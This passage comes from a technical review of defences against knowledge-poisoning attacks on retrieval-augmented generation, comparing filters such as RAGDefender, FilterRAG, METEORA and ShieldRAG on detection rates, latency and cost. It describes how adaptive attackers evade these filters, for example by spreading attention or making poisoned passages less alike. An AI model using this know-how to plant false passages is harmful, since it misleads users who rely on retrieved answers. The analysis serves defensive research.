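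Choudhary and colleagues planted one poisoned passage among ten. When the attack had worked on ordinary RAG, the filter removed the poisoned passage 86% of the time on average. CorruptRAG's false corrections are hard to reject by reading, but the filter reduced its average success rate across three question sets from 22% to 8% with Mistral-7B and from 49% to 27% with Llama 2. On clean search results, the filter removed at least one passage in 24% of cases, and accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 6 points.

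They then tested attackers who knew the filter and could see the model's internals and all the other retrieved passages. These attackers searched for text that kept the false answer while spreading attention more evenly. They succeeded on 22% of questions on average, ranging from 10% to 35% depending on the model, question set and search method.

Each rate comes from only 20 questions, so 35% is seven successes. The researchers favoured questions on which earlier attacks had worked, which probably raised the rates, but a better search method might raise them further. In the slowest setting, the search took up to five hours per question on average. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical at scale, but five hours may be acceptable to someone with a single valuable target.

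Hiding the model's internals may not always protect the system either. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention weights, so the researchers used those from Mistral-7B instead. An attacker could download the same model, though predicting which other passages would be retrieved would still be difficult.

### What attention adds to reading

The attention filter can catch a well-written, relevant falsehood that a verifier would accept, and it doesn't need the true answer to do so. But attention indicates which passages influenced the answer, not whether they are true. The method assumes that most passages are clean and that at least two of them support the correct answer.

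A contract with only one clause on governing law doesn't meet this condition. The Nevada clause could attract most of the attention before any attack, and the filter might remove it. The filter may also miss several matching poisoned passages, because they share the influence and none stands out. It therefore has much the same weakness as Cordon-MAS and other defences that compare passages.

Combining different checks still helps against a single poisoned passage. Adding the attention filter to RobustRAG's keyword voting raised accuracy under attack and lowered the attack success rate in all 18 settings that Choudhary and colleagues tested.

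A verifier might benefit in the same way from being paired with the attention filter. If METEORA's verifier misses 53% of poisoned passages, the attention filter misses 14%, and their errors are unrelated, about 7% would pass both. However, these rates were measured on different kinds of poison, and an attacker who knew about both checks would look for passages that pass both.

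## What verification costs

Checking retrieved passages takes time and money for every question, though very few questions will ever involve a poisoned document. A verifier like METEORA's can triple the amount of text that models have to process. This is still cheap if the verifier is a small model, and the bigger drawback is often that the verifier discards good evidence or the system stops answering some questions.

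### Calls, tokens and waiting

The price of a check depends on how many tokens the models read and write. The delay depends more on how many model calls must run one after another, because independent calls can run at the same time.

The table shows the number of calls for $k$ passages, including the call that generates the final answer. For ShieldRAG, $k$ is the number of passages left after its first filter.

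| Design | Model calls | Calls for $k = 10$ | Longest chain of waiting calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier that reads each passage separately | $k+1$ | 11 | 2 |
| METEORA, with running summaries | $k+2$ | 12 | 12 |
| ReliabilityRAG | $k+1$ | 11 | 2 |
| ShieldRAG | $2k+3$ | 23 | 4 |

METEORA makes one extra call to write the rationales. Its verifier calls must run one after another because each prompt includes summaries of the passages before it. ReliabilityRAG also needs $k(k-1)/2$ entailment checks for $k$ passages, or 45 for ten, but a small classifier does these on pairs of short answers, and they can all run at once.

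ShieldRAG makes two calls per surviving passage, one to write a candidate answer and one to rewrite the question around it. It makes three more to select the claims, write down the model's own knowledge and produce the final answer, for a total of 13 calls if five passages survive. Wei and colleagues report an average of nine calls, which implies that about three of the five retrieved passages typically survive. Each candidate also triggers another search that returns up to five passages, so with three candidates the claim-selection call may process 15 passages, compared with five in ordinary RAG.

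Running summaries also add tokens. If each passage has $L$ tokens, each summary $s$, and the question, rationales and instructions together $h$, the verifier reads

$$k(h+L) + s\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens per question. With $L = 512$, $h = 300$ and $s = 50$, ten passages require 10,370 tokens, and the summaries make up about a fifth of that. For the 33 passages that METEORA selects on average from merger agreements, the total is about 53,200 tokens, and half of them are summaries.

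### Measured running times

Wei and colleagues timed six systems on 100 questions from each of their three question sets, running Llama-3.1-8B on their own graphics cards. Ordinary RAG took about 0.4 seconds per question and ShieldRAG took about 2. The last column shows accuracy without poisoned documents, averaged over the three question sets and all three generators in their main comparison.

| System | Calls per question | Time relative to ordinary RAG | Accuracy without poison |
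|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 1.0 | 80.1% |
| Astute RAG | 2 | 1.6 | 81.2% |
| TrustRAG | 3 | 1.9–2.0 | 80.6% |
| InstructRAG | 1 | 2.0 | 64.1% |
| RobustRAG | 11 | 3.4 | 62.4% |
| ShieldRAG | 9 | 4.6–4.9 | 85.4% |

The number of calls doesn't predict the delay well. InstructRAG makes only one call but takes twice as long as ordinary RAG, probably because it writes an explanation before the answer. RobustRAG makes more calls than ShieldRAG but is faster. Each RobustRAG call processes little text and doesn't have to wait for the others. ShieldRAG can't rewrite a question until it has a candidate answer, or select claims until the second search is done.

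RobustRAG's 11 calls are hard to explain. For five passages, one call per passage and one to combine the results would make six, so this version may have processed ten passages or made two calls per passage. InstructRAG's low accuracy comes mostly from the Llama set-up that seemed faulty. With GPT-4o, it scored 84% to 92%.

ShieldRAG's higher accuracy means that its extra calls help even when nobody attacks, but this depends on the retriever. With Mistral-Nemo-12B and a different retriever, Contriever-MS, ShieldRAG lowered accuracy on clean Natural Questions from 79% to 70%, so an operator would wait almost five times as long for less accurate answers.

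### METEORA's two sets of timings

The 2025 preprint of *Ranking Free RAG* reports that METEORA took 22.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.02 seconds for re-ranking with SBERT and 18.9 for RankRAG, which has a language model rank the passages. The ICML 2026 version reports that METEORA was faster than competing systems, taking 2.91 seconds in total compared with their 4.04 and 4.61. The verifier accounts for about 1.14 of METEORA's 2.91 seconds.

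The times in the two versions appear to cover different steps. The preprint's times seem to cover only the work done before the generator starts, since an 8-billion-parameter model can't read several passages and write an answer in 0.02 seconds. The later totals seem to include the generator, since re-ranking alone would not take four seconds.

This explains why the re-rankers' times rose from 0.02 seconds to about 4, but not why METEORA's fell from 22.6 to 2.91. If the later total includes more work, it should be longer. The preprint averages over several passage lengths, including short ones that require more verifier calls, but that alone is unlikely to account for an eightfold difference. Faster software for running the model, different hardware or shorter rationales could have contributed.

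Running verifier calls at the same time is another possible reason. METEORA selects about 12 passages on average. At the 0.4 seconds per call that Wei and colleagues measured for ordinary RAG with the same model, 12 calls in a row would take nearly five seconds, not 1.14. The preprint mentions batches of five. If a batch contains passages for the same question, the verifier can't use the summary of one while it checks another. Any two of the 12 passages would share a batch about a third of the time, and the verifier then couldn't notice a contradiction between them. Batching would save time but weaken a check that already finds very little.

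### When METEORA's saving disappears

METEORA's speed in the ICML version depends on giving the generator a shorter prompt, 12,230 input tokens instead of 36,890. The competing systems' prompts are longer because they need more passages to reach the same recall.

By a rough calculation, METEORA makes up for the verifier's 1.14 seconds only if it shortens the generator's prompt by more than about 12,400 tokens. Without the verifier, METEORA would have taken 1.77 seconds, 2.27 less than the faster competitor. If the whole difference comes from the 24,660 tokens that the generator doesn't have to read, each thousand tokens saves about 0.09 seconds. The real threshold is probably higher because METEORA also has to make up for the time it spends writing rationales.

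On the financial reports, the re-rankers needed no more evidence than METEORA to reach the same recall, so there was no saving to offset the time spent on verification. The saving would also be too small in any system that gives the generator five or ten short passages, as the attack studies usually do. Ten passages of 512 tokens total only 5,120 tokens, so even removing all of them wouldn't save enough time. A re-ranker that also added neighbouring passages might need a much shorter prompt too.

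METEORA also saves fewer tokens than it appears to. The verifier has to read every passage that later reaches the generator, so the two models together process at least 24,460 tokens, which is at most about a third fewer than 36,890, rather than two thirds fewer. This can still save a lot of money if the generator is expensive and the verifier is cheap.

### RAGDefender: filtering without a language model

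A system can also filter passages without asking a language model to judge them. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which relies on the unusual similarity between poisoned passages for the same question. The paper reports an average cosine similarity on MS-MARCO of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between clean ones.

For a question that one passage can answer, RAGDefender first estimates how many passages are poisoned. It divides the passages into two clusters and finds the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it treats the larger cluster as poisoned, and otherwise the smaller one. The size of that cluster, $N$, is the estimate. The system then finds the $N(N-1)/2$ most similar pairs among all the passages (at least one pair) and discards the $N$ passages that score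 highest for appearing in them. For questions that combine several documents, it bases the estimate on each passage's average and median similarity to the others.

RAGDefender takes 0.774 seconds per question on an ordinary processor. Kim and colleagues measured 9.552 seconds for RobustRAG and 1.187 for Discern-and-Answer, which trains a model to notice conflicting passages. The comparison with RobustRAG overstates RAGDefender's advantage. RAGDefender's time barely changes with the generator, which suggests that it covers only the filter, and RobustRAG's average includes some slow local models. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG took 3.8 seconds.

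They also give dollar costs for GPT-4o, less than one cent for RAGDefender and $59 for RobustRAG, but it isn't clear how many questions the $59 covers. If it covers 100, each question would cost 59 cents, which seems far too much for a few short passages, so the running times are more useful.

RAGDefender's main test used questions from Natural Questions, each with 20 poisoned and five clean passages. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG reduced it to 69% and Discern-and-Answer to 24%. RAGDefender detected 94% of the poisoned passages, but it estimated that 21.4 of the 25 passages were poisoned, on average. If it discarded that many, it removed about 19 poisoned passages and two or three of the five clean ones.

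This did little harm because only one of the five clean passages contained the answer and the other four were irrelevant. The useful passage didn't closely resemble any other, so the filter tended to keep it. The same rule could do serious damage in the many real collections that repeat important facts. Suppose five news reports name Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI in similar words, and one planted passage names Tim Cook. Most passages share the distinctive words, so RAGDefender treats the larger cluster as poisoned. It discards the five reports and gives the generator only the passage about Cook.

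The system can fail to remove a lone poisoned passage even when it correctly estimates that there is only one. With $N = 1$, it considers only the most similar pair of passages. Both get the same score, so the rule doesn't determine which one to discard, and the poisoned passage may not be in the pair.

Kim and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. On MS-MARCO, with two poisoned passages for every clean one, attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence. With the defence, they succeeded 15% of the time when attackers made the poisoned passages less alike, 12% when they replaced words with synonyms, and 8% when they rephrased whole sentences. These are good results for a filter that needs so little computation. The filter was less effective in BlendedRAG, a system that combines several search methods, where attacks still succeeded 62% of the time under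 heavier poisoning. Results were also inconsistent with more than ten retrieved passages.

### FilterRAG: counting words after a small model answers

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues describe FilterRAG, which uses a small language model to answer the question from each passage alone, but not to judge the evidence. FilterRAG then calculates the passage's *frequency density*, which is the number of times words similar to those in the question and the model's answer occur in the passage, divided by the number of different words in the passage. It discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more.

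PoisonedRAG passages tend to have a high density because they repeat the question and the false answer. But density doesn't measure truth, so a true passage can also score high. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the sentence "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI" has seven different words, all of which occur in the question or the answer. Its density is 1, so FilterRAG would discard it. A long Wikipedia paragraph with the same fact would probably pass.

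Edemacu and colleagues retrieved two poisoned and two clean passages per question and gave the generator up to two of those that passed. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, the threshold had a large effect.

| Density threshold | Poisoned share of passages reaching the generator | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
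| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

For every 100 questions, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 prevented four successful attacks but lost about 22 correct answers. The best threshold for one attack may be wrong for another, and Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG. They also trained a classifier that combines the density with perplexity and other measurements. It usually kept more clean passages, but they trained it on poisoned text made to imitate the passages in the test.

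The filter needs one call to a small model for each retrieved passage. In this test, it checked four passages to supply two. Edemacu and colleagues give no running times and leave the computational overhead to future work.

Replacing Llama 3 with the weaker Llama 2 in the filter raised the poisoned share from 6.5% to 21.5% and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 78.6%. A cheaper verifier may therefore not be worth the savings on each call, even when it only has to write a short answer.

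### What a day of checking costs

Suppose a company's system answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves ten 512-token passages for each. The generator reads about 5,320 tokens per question and writes 100. A verifier with running summaries reads the 10,370 tokens calculated earlier and writes about 700, mostly summaries. At illustrative prices, a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and a large one costs $2 and $10.

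| Task | Tokens read per day | Tokens written per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model writes the answers | 53.2 million | 1 million | $116 |
| Small model verifies | 103.7 million | 7 million | $13 |
| Large model verifies | 103.7 million | 7 million | $277 |

At these assumed prices, a small verifier adds about 11% to the bill, while using the large model for both jobs more than triples it. The comparison depends on the ratio between the two prices, so it would stay the same if all prices fell by half.

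The summaries are expensive for what they contribute. Without them, the large verifier would read 8,120 tokens per question and write perhaps 200, which would cut its daily cost from $277 to $182. It could also check all ten passages at once. METEORA uses the summaries to find contradictions, but contradictions accounted for less than 2% of its flags, so an operator might do better to spend the money on a stronger verifier or a separate entailment check.

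More elaborate checking isn't always worth paying for either, as the costly fact-by-fact checks in *GPE* showed.

### Checking documents once, when they enter

The operator could instead check each passage when it enters the collection and store the result, which adds no delay when someone asks a question. The Wikipedia collection used with Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages, so checking them all takes as many calls as checking ten passages for each of about 268,000 questions. At 10,000 questions a day, checking in advance would start to save calls after 27 days. It would do so much sooner for a small company collection, but might never do so for a crawl of the open web, because most of its pages will never be retrieved.

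Edited passages need a new check. If 1% of the Wikipedia passages changed every day, rechecking them would take about 26,800 calls a day, far fewer than the 100,000 needed to check ten passages for each question.

The main drawback of checking documents on entry is that no one has asked a question yet, so the check can't test whether a passage meets a rationale. That test produced nearly all of METEORA's detections. An entry check can still look for gibberish, hidden instructions and claims that conflict with the model's own knowledge.

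An entry check can compare a new passage with the most similar ones already in the collection. If a contract specifies Nevada law and someone adds a document that specifies Delaware law, an entailment check could detect the conflict before anyone asks which law applies. It couldn't determine which is right, but a member of staff could look at the new document and at who added it. Such a review is much harder while a user is waiting for an answer. However, every genuine correction would also raise an alarm, and passages planted before the checks began would count as established evidence.

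Searching a document for hidden instructions doesn't depend on the user's question, so the system can do it once, when the document enters the collection. Repeating the search at every retrieval would waste computation. The system could also extract and store each passage's claims at entry, which would leave only the comparison of relevant claims to do for each question.

### Checking only doubtful cases

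Wei and colleagues suggest reducing ShieldRAG's computation by varying how much verification each question gets. A lightweight test could decide which passages or questions to verify more closely. If the test sends a share $f$ of the passages to the verifier, the number of verifier calls falls to $f$ times the original.

If a cheap first test decides which passages the verifier checks, the verifier misses any poisoned passage that the test doesn't forward. If the first test forwards a share $r_1$ of the poisoned passages and the verifier catches a share $r_2$ of those, the combination catches $r_1 r_2$. A test that forwards 20% of all passages and 90% of the poisoned ones would save 80% of the verifier calls, and a verifier with METEORA's recall of 47% would still catch 42% of the poisoned passages. But with the perplexity filter from METEORA's experiment as the first test, the combination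 could catch at most 7%, however good the verifier was. An attacker would also need to evade only the weaker first test, because passages it doesn't flag never reach the verifier.

A conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved passages may be a better trigger for verification. In the Astute RAG study, such conflicts arose for about a fifth of questions. A system that verified only those would skip most checks, though it would need an extra call per question to get the model's answer from memory. Poison that changes an answer the model knows would nearly always trigger verification. But if the question is about a private contract, the model has no remembered answer to compare, so the system would have to verify every question or leave the most vulnerable ones unprotected.

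### Lost evidence and unanswered questions

A defence that makes ordinary answers slightly worse can do more harm than the attacks it stops. Suppose a share $p$ of questions is under attack, the defence lowers attack success by $\Delta$, and it loses a share $\ell$ of correct answers on the other questions. It prevents more wrong answers than it causes only if

$$p > \frac{\ell}{\Delta + \ell}.$$

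In the RAGDefender tests with Gemini, the filter reduced attack success by 87 percentage points and accuracy on clean Natural Questions by about 2%. At these rates, the filter would prevent more errors than it caused only if more than 2.2% of all questions were under attack. Kim and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy on clean questions with the other generators, so with those the filter would be worth using at any rate of attack.

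Some errors do more harm than others, though. If a planted answer does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, perhaps because it sends a payment to the attacker, the threshold falls to about one question in 4,400. A hospital and a film database could reasonably choose different filters even if they faced the same number of attacks.

Refusing to answer is safer than giving a false answer, but someone may then have to find the answer by hand. Cordon-MAS refused 40% of questions when no documents were poisoned. At 10,000 questions a day, that would be 4,000 refusals. If staff spent two minutes on each, the work would take about 133 hours a day and cost far more than any of the model calls in the daily example.
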